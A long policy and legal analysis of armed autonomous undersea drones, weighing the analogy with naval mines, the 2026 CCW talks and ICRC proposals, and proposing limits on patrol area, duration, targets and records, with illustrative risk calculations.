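The limit on target types is new, and it is probably the most useful of the measures for ships. Mine law has never required navies to narrow their target profiles, although San Remo rule 83 gives them an incentive by waiving the duty to give notice if they do.

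In den Bosch deleted the reference to the number of engagements because delegations disagreed on whether they needed it alongside a limit on the scale of the operation. Türkiye supported the deletion, arguing that nobody can sensibly fix a number in advance for an operation in which several platforms act together. Stop Killer Robots said it struggled to see why a state that meant to uphold the law would not consider the number, and called a system with unlimited engagements neither lawful nor acceptable. Mine law never needed such a rule because a mine explodes once and a CAPTOR held one torpedo. A drone that carries several torpedoes and returns to reload would be the first undersea weapon for which the rule mattered. Even then, capping each drone's engagements would do little by itself, since a navy could launch fifty drones.

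The rule on mission parameters is meant to stop a weapon from changing its own instructions, for instance through machine learning during a mission. Türkiye wanted a system that has lost contact to be allowed to defend itself, navigate safely and finish its task. Its closing statement recorded an understanding that the text permits autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a person has already authorised. An undersea drone would need some of that freedom to steer around a fishing fleet. Self-protection is more troubling, because the Turkish statement covers both fleeing a patrol boat that comes too close and torpedoing it.

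The December draft left out some of the oldest duties in mine law. It did not require anyone to warn shipping, record where a weapon is, leave a safe route or collect the weapon after the war, and none of these duties appears among the revisions that In den Bosch explained to delegates on 3 September. The delegates were probably thinking of aerial drones and missiles, which come down within hours. These duties matter at least as much for an armed drone that could lie on the seabed after an armistice as they do for a mine.

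### What the Red Cross would add

Before the September session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but identified two serious omissions.

The Red Cross wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, including any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording comes almost exactly from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel land mines. The Red Cross doubts that a machine could reliably spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. At sea the ban would change little, because mines and torpedoes respond to hulls and engines, though it would rule out a device that targeted divers.

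The other proposal would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, and the Red Cross names warships as an example. A warship will very likely still be a lawful target when the weapon reaches it, but a civilian bus or ferry that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. The December draft included a version of this rule that would have limited autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, but the rule was gone by the summer.

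This proposal would change more for undersea weapons than any other under discussion. It would barely restrict a navy that hunts submarines, since CAPTOR's designers had already limited that mine to submerged vessels and enemy signatures. But it would forbid a navy to set an autonomous mine for tankers, even those fuelling the enemy's fleet, and would rule out mining like Operation Starvation with any weapon it covered. Existing mine law does not go that far. The rule would still leave neutral warships at risk of misidentification.

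A third provision was dropped late in the talks. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross complained in a further paper, for the November conference, that the final text left out a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable behaviour even though the ban had broad support. In den Bosch had also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful systems, because some delegations would not accept the treaty term "shall" and he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report over it.

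### The November 2026 Review Conference

By August more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

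The CCW decides by consensus, so governments that opposed a treaty could block it, however few they were. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that states could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. They argued that states should deal with the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion.

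The conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed wording was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disagreement. On Friday night the majority replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and then deferred the question of legal force. Russia's delegation still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", reportedly because it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three on Saturday morning, states had dropped both terms and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

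The mandate gives the expert group ten days of meetings a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and a report is due in 2028. The group must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The new mandate is a small advance because it covers the instrument itself, while the old one covered only its elements. The conference also endorsed the September elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, which is a reasonable forecast because Russia or the United States could veto any later step.

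A protocol without the large naval powers would bind only the states that joined it, but it would be sturdier than Hague VIII, because states that have accepted a CCW protocol remain bound towards one another even when other states in the war have not accepted it. The experts will also have to decide whether to exclude anti-ship mines, as the mine protocol does. If they do, they will need to say whether an encapsulated torpedo counts as an anti-ship mine.

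## Does the lawfulness of mines show that autonomous weapons are lawful?

Governments that see no need for a treaty on autonomous weapons often point out that armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Naval mines are the oldest example, and probably the closest one to an armed undersea drone. The argument from mines to drones has four steps:

1. A mine engages ships that no person has picked.
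2. The law accepts mines, with limits.
3. An armed undersea drone differs from a mine in no way that matters legally.
4. An armed undersea drone is therefore lawful within the same limits.

Writers seldom set out all four steps, and the US government comes closest to relying on them. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States wrote that states had for many decades used weapons that can select and engage targets "without legal controversy". Its examples were the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and homing weapons that lock on to a target after launch. An earlier US paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, also starts from existing state practice. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, begins its history of such weapons with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped Second World War torpedo that homed on sound. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous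 Weapon Systems* (2014), by Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, three lawyers who oppose a ban, starts with landmines and undersea mines.

Air defence is a poor precedent for a drone that is out of contact, because a Patriot crew watches the system and can stop it. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds that operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and that many of these weapons stay in one place. It treats mines as the exception, because armies and navies have used them with far fewer restrictions. Anyone who defends such a drone by precedent therefore has to rely on mines, which states have long left armed and unattended.

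### Does a mine select its target?

One objection to the first step is that a trigger only reacts. A contact mine doesn't compare ships and choose one, so its lawfulness may show nothing about weapons that do. Anderson and colleagues write that mines fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon only if "select" means "triggered" and not "selection among" targets. They then set mines aside and discuss weapons designed to choose targets.

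The objection holds for the contact mine but not for CAPTOR, the moored torpedo launcher. The ICRC, whose definition covers even simple mines, stresses that the user does not know what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. For the law on attacks, the user's knowledge is the more useful test, because not knowing these things makes distinction and precautions difficult whether or not the mechanism selects a target.

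Using CAPTOR instead of the contact mine as the example makes the comparison with drones work, but the legal authority for mines gets weaker as they become more like drones. Contact mines have their own treaty and more than a century of use in war. Support for influence mines comes from military manuals and from what navies did in the Second World War and off Vietnam. For CAPTOR, there is little more than the absence of protest.

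### Why states accepted mines, and why most gave up one kind

The second step accurately describes current law. States regard naval mines as lawful in themselves, as Chatham House notes, unlike the landmines that most states have renounced by treaty. Critics object that states accepted naval mines grudgingly. In the preamble to Hague VIII in 1907, states conceded that a ban was impossible, and the British delegate denied that an act was lawful just because the text did not prohibit it. On this view, the delegates tolerated one weapon they could not ban, and their concession should not cover later weapons.

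The objection has some force, but many rules of war began as compromises and still bind states. A treaty that regulates how navies build and lay mines also implies that they may lay them. The International Court of Justice condemned the American mining of Nicaragua's ports because it was a use of force and was done in secret, but did not hold that mines were unlawful weapons. The 1907 compromise does not show, however, that the delegates thought it acceptable for a machine to choose its targets, since their debates were about coastal defence, drifting mines and trade.

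Dunley sees the same history as a warning to the people now negotiating on autonomous weapons. He calls mines the original autonomous weapons because they were the first military devices to remove people from the decision to attack. British opinion was almost unanimously against them, and Prime Minister Herbert Asquith called the mine "a hellish device". Yet within weeks of war breaking out in 1914, his cabinet was discussing mines specifically as a way to hit neutral ships, and by October he had ordered their use on what he called a Napoleonic scale.

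Dunley concludes that a shared belief that a weapon is immoral does not produce arms control. For that, the disadvantages of using the weapon have to outweigh the advantages, and states need enough transparency to trust one another's compliance. Mines met neither condition, since they were cheap and effective and let a state plausibly deny responsibility. Each navy also expected its rivals to use them and prepared to do the same.

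Recent events support his two conditions. The disputes over who mined what in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 show that deniability is still valuable, and undersea drones would offer more of it because they can leave the scene. The United States has suggested that automatic logs in autonomous weapons could strengthen accountability. A drone's log would help if its owner published it, but no state has offered to release such logs.

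The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the main counterexample to Dunley's pessimism and the strongest objection to treating the acceptance of mines as settled. States agreed to the ban in 1997, a year after tightening the CCW's restrictions. The 1996 rules resembled those for naval mines, with fences, warnings and limits on how long a mine could stay active. Most governments decided that such measures did not protect civilians well enough. The ICRC credits the ban with greatly reducing the number of mine victims.

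The landmine treaty, though, bans only mines that a person sets off, which is less than campaigners sometimes suggest. Mines that a vehicle sets off remain lawful, and an anti-ship mine is closer to those. The ICRC's proposals for autonomous weapons also distinguish between people and objects. The distinction makes sense if military objects are easier to recognise than soldiers. That is true of submarines, but a warship with commercial engines is harder to recognise, and a mine that hits a ferry by mistake may kill hundreds of people at once.

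The ban also binds only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia, China and India never did. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) write in *Out of the Loop* that debates about banning weapons tend to go off course, and that the US government's perception of this tendency helped keep the country out of the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia. Their departure supports Dunley's view that restraint lasts only while states think they can safely maintain it.

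Supporters of the argument from mines can also say that states would not have needed a treaty to ban anti-personnel mines if the general rules of war had already outlawed them. That is a fair point about current law, but the same history shows that states can stop accepting a weapon after decades of using it.

The ICRC thinks the best time to act is before armed forces adopt a weapon. States renounced small exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995, both before anyone had used the weapon in battle, and compliance was easy because no state had to give anything up. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* (2026) likewise recommends the history of weapons treaties as a better guide than abstract questions about algorithms. Armed undersea drones are still rare enough for early rules to be possible. But blinding lasers were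 probably never as useful to armed forces as a weapon that can hunt submarines without risking a crew.

### When the mine can move

The third step, that a drone is legally like a mine, is the hardest to defend. Existing law is much stricter on drifting mines than on anchored ones, so movement matters. Sparrow and Lucas point out that the law bans drifting mines that stay live even though any particular one is very unlikely to hit any particular ship. A navy therefore cannot answer the objection merely by showing that its drone would seldom attack the wrong vessel.

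UNIDIR asked in 2015 how a weapon that moves without control differs from one that steers itself. The answer depends largely on how far the navy lets the drone roam. If the navy confines the drone to a few square miles and announces the boundary, it is reasonable to compare it to a moored minefield, because it does much the same job. The comparison fails if the drone travels a long route. A drone moving at three knots, with sensors that reach two nautical miles to either side, searches nearly 300 square nautical miles a day. A CAPTOR mine threatened about 50 in total over its whole time in place.

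Mines have stayed armed for years, so the difficulty with autonomous weapons comes less from long duration itself than from combining it with a wide area. The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because nobody can make the legal judgements afterwards. The user must therefore consider in advance every strike the weapon could make, throughout the area and the period. An officer who mines one harbour entrance can study its ferry timetable and fishing season, but one who sends a drone along 2,000 miles of coast has to do the same for every port on the way.

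Contact mines already attack a broad class of targets, since they detonate against any hull that touches them. But navies have been able to defend these mines by pointing to their fixed positions and to the notices warning ships to avoid the area. A drone set to attack any large surface ship would have an equally crude target profile without those safeguards, so it would be harder to justify than either a contact mine or a CAPTOR.

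Some critics' main objection to autonomous weapons is that they can be unpredictable. The ICRC argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand or predict what it will do, and it is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after launch. It adds that groups of drones acting together may behave in ways that nobody programmed. Mines can also be unpredictable, as when American mines exploded during a solar storm in 1972, but their target profiles do not change in the water. A navy could answer most of this objection by freezing a drone's software before launch and testing that version. The objection would then apply only to drones that keep learning at sea, or whose designers cannot explain how they classify ships.

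### Would better sensors make drones safer?

Defenders of drones reply that the differences between mines and drones can favour drones. A contact mine can sink a ferry or a frigate, while a drone with good sensors may let the ferry pass. The United States argued in 2024 that new bans could be counterproductive because they would hold back "smart" weapons and leave armed forces with "dumb" ones. War on the Rocks has published the same argument about anti-vehicle mines, that AI could make them more compliant with the law by reducing harm to civilians.

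This may well be right for a weapon that replaces a mine in the same place. If a navy is going to block a channel anyway, it should prefer a mine that spares ferries. The result can be different when the new weapon goes where nobody would have laid a mine. Suppose a notice keeps all but one civilian ship out of a contact minefield, and that ship sinks. A drone that misjudges only one merchant ship in a thousand, but meets 3,000 on its patrol, would be expected to attack three. These figures are invented, because navies do not publish the real ones, but they show that the expected harm depends on how many ships the weapon meets as well as on its error rate.

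The American position would also let a navy cite the humanitarian benefits of drones as a reason against restrictions while continuing to lay contact mines. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for the Geneva talks, the United States wrote that the existence of "smart" weapons should not oblige states to use them instead of "dumb" ones. Under the ICRC's stricter reading of the duty of precaution, an attacker may have to replace an autonomous weapon with another feasible one that would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm.

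The United States has itself weakened the comparison between mines and drones. In its 2024 submission, it calls autonomous weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons" because people rely on them to select and engage targets, and the Pentagon's autonomy policy excludes mines. The United States does not treat this difference as a reason to think the weapons unlawful, but says it changes how the law applies, for instance by letting engineers consider targeting questions while they design the weapon. That position is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law on mines simply carries over to drones.

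Zeith, an ICRC legal adviser, argues in *Waging warfare at sea* that traditional naval law reflects the priorities of a few imperial powers and cannot decide the future on its own. At the start of 2025, the merchant fleet had about 112,500 ships registered in more than 150 countries, and ships carry some 80 per cent of world trade. Some scholars defend looser standards at sea, arguing that fewer civilians are there. The ICRC rejects that view, and according to Zeith several states have too. Her argument doesn't make mines unlawful, but it is a reason not to assume that new weapons must get every allowance states made for mines.

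### The ethical case

Sparrow and Lucas write about ethics because they think a lawful act can still be wrong. They describe two ways to understand the duties of distinction and proportionality. If these duties exist to protect civilians, a machine that does as well as a careful officer satisfies them, and using one that does better might be required. If the duties are demands on the person who decides to kill, a machine cannot satisfy them, because no human intention is present at the moment of attack.

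Sparrow and Lucas do not settle the question and suspect that they disagree about it. Sparrow has argued that machines will not be able to judge proportionality for the foreseeable future, while Lucas is more hopeful. Another objection to autonomous weapons is that no human will is present at the moment of killing. People who hold this view have difficulty accepting naval mines, because no human will is present when a mine explodes either. They could say that the minelayer's decision is the act of killing, delayed by the mechanism, but a navy could say the same about launching a drone. They could also conclude that mines were always wrong, which is roughly what Edwardian opinion held.

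Sparrow and Lucas treat the lack of protest against CAPTOR as limited evidence that people can live with such weapons. They expect opinion to change sharply the first time an autonomous weapon hits a passenger ship. They also suggest that a crew's reluctance to sail near such weapons may reflect a belief that only people should be responsible for decisions to kill, not just a mistake about risk.

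One possible compromise is for the weapon to refer the decision to a person whenever the risk of error passes some threshold. But communicating under water is difficult, and Sparrow and Lucas note that a machine that cannot distinguish warships from other ships may be no better at estimating its risk of error.

Mine law also never had to address the duty to rescue. People at sea are expected to rescue anyone in the water, including enemies, if they can do so without serious danger to themselves. Nobody expects this of a mine or a cruise missile. But a large drone that behaves like a submarine could be built with inflatable rafts or an emergency beacon, and it has no crew to endanger by staying. A navy would object that the beacon reveals the drone's position, but the authors expect that the navy would have trouble persuading other countries to put a machine's safety above the lives of people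 in the water.

All the same, they think that states will probably end up permitting armed drones, as they did with submarines.

### What follows, and from which steps

The argument from mines can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak one is that a weapon does not become unlawful merely because it selects its target after release. This conclusion needs only the argument's first two steps, because a single lawful weapon that works this way disproves a general ban, whether or not drones resemble mines. The example does have to be an influence mine or an encapsulated torpedo, because a contact mine is open to the objection that it selects nothing.

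Many advocates of new rules accept the weak conclusion. The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, and it calls for a treaty because they are difficult to use lawfully. The SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) found that the law does not specify in general how much a person must do. States disagree about whether it regulates only the effects of an attack or also requires people to make certain judgements. The lawfulness of mines is evidence against a requirement that a person judge at the moment of the explosion, but it is compatible with a duty to judge before release, so it does not settle which of the two views is correct.

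The strong conclusion is that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. The United States took this position in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), which calls existing law "a comprehensive framework". It was a minority position by autumn 2021, when, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), most states at the CCW talks wanted a binding instrument.

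The argument from mines to the strong conclusion needs the third step and a premise that its supporters rarely state, namely that the limits on mines work and would also work for drones. Several of those limits assume that the weapon stays where the navy put it, so a navy using a drone could comply with much of mine law and still do little to protect shipping. Compliance has also been too uneven to show that the limits work even for mines.

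Boulanin and colleagues offer a way to test the strong conclusion without relying on mines. They argue that for a weapon's use to be lawful, people must be able to foresee its effects, limit them as the law demands, and trace what happened back to those responsible. A moored mine in a charted field can meet all three conditions if it works as designed. The general rules impose the same conditions on a roaming drone but do not specify how large an area or how long a patrol is compatible with them. The ICRC wants a treaty partly because states that agree on the general rules draw different limits from them.

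Supporters of existing law also think it needs work. Anderson and colleagues want to adapt it and propose a process for regulating how states develop, deploy and use autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United States and six allies submitted draft articles on how the present rules apply to these weapons. Under the draft, a commander who relies on a weapon to select targets must act in good faith and with due diligence, which depends partly on how well the weapon is likely to perform and what alternatives are available. One provision would suit a minefield well. It lets a commander operate a weapon in a specific location that is itself a military objective in order to keep the enemy out, but it does not specify how large that location may be.

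## Applying the rules to a sixty-day undersea patrol

This section uses an invented patrol, with illustrative numbers, to show the effects of limiting a drone's area and time at sea.

### The odds of a wrong attack

A navy launches an undersea drone that carries several torpedoes and patrols out of contact for 60 days. At 3 knots it can travel 4,320 nautical miles. On the way it comes close enough to 300 merchant ships and 2 enemy warships to compare each one with its target profile.

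Suppose the drone mistakes a merchant ship for a target once in 1,000 meetings. Over 300 meetings, the chance that it attacks at least one merchant ship is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 per cent. If the error rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

Suppose also that the drone attacks 90 per cent of the warships it meets. On average it will make 1.8 attacks on warships and 0.3 on merchant ships, so about one attack in seven will be on a merchant ship. The share is this high, even though the sensors correctly identify 99.9 per cent of merchant ships, because merchant ships outnumber warships by 150 to 1. If the navy sent out ten such drones, the chance that they would attack at least one merchant ship would be about 95 per cent.

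The formula treats each meeting as independent, which is an assumption in the drone's favor. If one type of ferry matches the profile for a frigate, the drone will probably attack every such ferry it meets until it runs out of torpedoes. The count of 300 also leaves out fishing boats. Smit and Thynne, legal advisers at the Red Cross, put the world's fishing fleet at more than 4.6 million vessels. Most fishing boats are small enough for a sensible profile to exclude, but the navy would have to test that.

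To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the navy would need about 30,000 recorded ship passes without a false alarm. Collecting them would take about seven months even in a strait as busy as Hormuz was in 2025, and many would be repeat visits by the same ships.

The lawfulness of a 26 per cent risk is unsettled. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle makes an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By analogy, a commander who knew the odds of this patrol would find it hard to argue that sinking a freighter was unforeseeable. At 3 per cent, one could argue either that the sinking was foreseeable or that it was not.

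UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides the closest published comparison. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.) In one scenario, a fictional state wants to deny a busy chokepoint to its enemy. It can send drones to lay mines, or it can station autonomous weapons that attack vessels entering a defined zone. The compendium includes questions about whether the deactivation rules of Hague VIII apply, what warning the state owes and how much risk to neutral shipping is acceptable. It gives no answers because it is meant for exercises. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR scheduled four workshops for delegates on its scenarios during the September session in Geneva.

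### What each limit changes

The table changes one feature of the patrol at a time and keeps the error rate at one in 1,000 unless a row gives a different rate.

| Patrol | Merchant ships met | Chance of attacking at least one | Share of attacks that are on merchant ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 60 days | 300 | 26% | 1 in 7 |
| Error rate of 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 1 in 60 |
| Small announced area off a naval base | 30 | 3% | 1 in 60 |
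| 15 days | 75 | 7% | 1 in 7 |
| One attack, then disarm | Up to 300 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Submarines only, error rate of 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

A smaller area does not help by itself, because in a busy lane the drone would meet as many ships inside a small box as along a long route. The third row assumes that the navy confines the drone to a box 20 miles square off an enemy naval base and announces the box, and that nine merchant ships in ten go around it. Enemy warships still have to cross the box to use the base, so the drone still meets both. The navy may lose little by accepting this limit, because a drone whose sensors reach two miles to either side can search the whole box about every day and a half.

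A shorter mission lowers the chance of a wrong attack, but it does not change the ratio, because the drone also meets fewer warships. Four 15-day patrols in a row carry the same 26 per cent risk as one 60-day patrol. But shorter patrols let people read the drone's log, update the traffic data and correct a faulty profile between missions. Combining the 15-day limit with the small announced area brings the chance of a wrong attack below 1 per cent.

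The cap of one attack cuts the navy's expected attacks on warships by about half, from 1.8 to 0.9. But it also limits the damage from the ferry problem, since a drone with a faulty profile could attack only one ferry.

The submarine-only row assumes a depth limit like CAPTOR's, and that one of the two warships is a submarine. It leaves out neutral submarines. If the drone met one, and had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for an enemy, the overall chance of a wrong attack would again be about 10 per cent. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn of another scenario, in which a weapon hunting a submarine near an undersea cable might mistake a maintenance submersible for its target, or damage a cable that serves neutral states.

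### A standard drawn from mine law

A short standard for armed undersea drones could read as follows:

1. **Area.** The drone can attack only inside boundaries fixed before launch, which leave out all neutral waters.
2. **Expiry.** It cannot attack after a date, or after a number of attacks, fixed before launch.
3. **Targets.** It can attack only a stated class of enemy warship, using a profile tested against the traffic expected in the area.
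4. **Failure.** It disarms itself at once if it leaves the area, loses track of its position or develops a fault, and it needs power to stay armed.
5. **Warning.** The user announces the area and the expiry date before launch and keeps a safe route open for neutral ships.
6. **Records.** The user keeps the settings and the planned route, and the drone logs every contact and attack.
7. **Recovery.** When the patrol or the war ends, the user collects the drone or tells the states concerned where to look for it.
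8. **Commander.** One named officer approves all of this before launch and answers for it.

Line 4 adapts Article 1 of Hague VIII to a weapon that moves. Lines 1, 5, 6 and 7 follow the rules on where navies may lay mines and what they must do about them afterwards, and line 8 gives a name to the duty of precaution in San Remo rule 46. Lines 2 and 3 go beyond mine law. The expiry date is closer to the measures discussed in the CCW talks, and the limit to warships is a narrower form of the limit the ICRC asked states to restore in August 2026.

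A navy that followed all eight lines could still break the law. The ICRC holds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions. It also wants a treaty to confine these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Such a treaty would forbid the original patrol, and probably the small box as well, since 30 merchant ships still enter it.

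### Four hard cases

**A strait full of neutral traffic.** With 138 transits a day, about 8,300 ships would pass in 60 days. If the drone met them all and mistook one in 1,000 for a target, it would attack about eight merchant ships. At one in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong attack would still be 56 per cent. Where ships have no other route, the fifth line rules out any drone set to attack surface ships, because the user cannot offer them a safe route. A submarine-only drone is harder to judge. Merchant ships could keep using the strait, but there would still be an 8 per cent chance that the drone would attack one over 60 days. Neutral submarines may also pass through submerged, so the user would have to tell their navies about the drone. A patrol of a few days in such a place might be defensible, but one of 60 days would not be.

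Suppose the fighting stops on day 20 but the drone cannot receive word of the ceasefire. If each warship is equally likely to turn up at any time in the patrol, there is an 84 per cent chance that the drone will attack at least one of them after the ceasefire. The standard as drafted allows this, because the expiry date is still 40 days away.

The remedy is to make permission to attack lapse unless someone renews it. If the drone disarmed itself after five days without a renewal, the chance of an attack on a warship after the ceasefire would fall to about 14 per cent at most. This is safer than relying on an order to stop, because a drone that misses the order stays armed. A large drone could receive renewals without transmitting, by coming near the surface to pick up a few bits of low-frequency radio. Navies would object that an enemy could disarm their drones by jamming the broadcast, and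 that coming up at all is risky.

If the drone has no such receiver, the two governments could write its announced area and expiry date into the ceasefire and keep their ships out until then. The user would have to admit that the drone was there. A commander who knew that an armed drone was still on patrol and kept quiet could be held responsible for what it hit.

**A drone that drifts into neutral waters.** If the motor fails in the middle of the 20-mile box, a one-knot current will carry the drone over the boundary in about ten hours. The fourth line then requires it to disarm, but it can do so only if it can still measure its position. If its navigation error grew by half of one per cent of the distance travelled, the error could exceed 20 miles by the end of a 60-day patrol, more than the width of a territorial sea. The user would need to keep the drone inside the boundary by a margin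 at least as wide as the likely error, or have it surface regularly to fix its position. Surfacing every five days to renew permission and fix its position would keep the error under two miles.

Unlike an old contact mine, the drone must need power to stay armed, so that it disarms even if everything fails at once. An independent backup timer would also help, and the ICRC asks for such a backup in weapons that their users cannot reach. States could also borrow the one-in-a-thousand limit on failures from the CCW's land mine protocol.

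A disarmed drone, like an expired mine, is still a nuisance in the approach to a neutral harbour. The user should warn the neutral government once it knows the drone is missing. Without scheduled reports, the user might not find out it is missing until day 60.

**A captured drone.** China took an American underwater glider in 2016, and a drone that patrols off an enemy coast is more exposed to capture. The log that lets investigators find out why a freighter sank would also give the captor the drone's target profile and route. The navy could encrypt the log and keep the key ashore. It could also make the drone erase its memory when opened, but this would destroy the evidence, so encryption fits the sixth line better. An explosive charge to stop people from opening the drone would break the fourth line if the drone had already left its area or expired, and it would endanger whoever recovered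 it, quite possibly a fishing crew.

### What outsiders could check, and what it costs in secrecy

| Duty | Could an outsider verify it? | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The announcement, yes; the setting, only in a captured drone. An attack outside the area would show a breach | High: the enemy learns where to search |
| Expiry | Only if the drone attacks too late or someone recovers it | Low, though the enemy can wait it out |
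| Targets | Hardly, unless the navy publishes trials | Low if the navy names only the class; high if it reveals the signatures |
| Failure | Yes, in a witnessed trial or on a recovered drone | Low |
| Warning and safe route | Yes, any ship's master can | High: the ambush is lost |
| Records | Not until the navy releases them | Low, unless an enemy reads a captured log |
| Recovery | Only if the navy declares how many drones it sent | Low after the war; high during it |
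| Commander | Only through an inquiry or a trial | Almost none |

Announcing the area lowered the risk as much as a tenfold improvement in the sensors did, but it is also among the duties that give up the most secrecy. Navies would probably accept the rules on expiry, failure and the commander and resist the rule on warning, which is roughly how they have treated mine law since 1907. A navy that wants to keep enemy submarines out of an area has less reason to resist, since an announcement helps it do so. Of the effective duties, limiting the target class gives up the least secrecy. A navy could announce that its drones attack only submarines and keep its library of signatures secret, though outsiders would have to trust the claim.

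A trial could settle some of the doubt about failures. Engineers could cut the power to a drone with an inert warhead, push it over its boundary or feed it false positions, while neutral observers checked each time that the firing circuit opened. The observers would learn little about the drone's sonar, but the trial would prove nothing about drones the navy later sent to sea with different software.

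Navies could use a method from computer security to make their records of a drone's settings verifiable. Before launch, the navy would compute a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the area, expiry date, target profile and commander's name. This short string of characters reveals nothing useful about the file but changes if anyone alters it. The navy would deposit the string with a neutral government or the Red Cross. If a merchant ship sank, or when the war ended, the navy could produce the file, and anyone could check that it matched. This would stop a government from inventing a lawful set of orders afterwards, but it could not prove that the crew had loaded that file into the drone. It also would not force a government to produce the file, though a refusal would raise suspicion.

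A captured drone would fill some of that gap. If the navy had left the boundaries and the expiry date unencrypted, the captor could read them and compare them with what the navy had announced. The captor could also alter them before showing them to the press, but the fingerprint would protect the navy against that.

The eighth line is harder to apply than to write. Boulanin and colleagues found it unclear whether responsibility for the decision to use an autonomous weapon lies with one person or several. For a long patrol, one group might build the profile, another estimate the traffic, and a third choose the route. Naming one officer does not excuse the others, but it gives an inquiry somewhere to start and means at least one person has seen the 26 per cent before launch.

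Outsiders also need to know that the drones exist. UNIDIR thinks the UN Register of Conventional Arms could help build trust over uncrewed craft, and almost half of the craft UNIDIR reviewed can carry weapons. Neighbours could learn from the register that a navy had bought armed drones. This falls short of the standard, but governments already know how to report such purchases.
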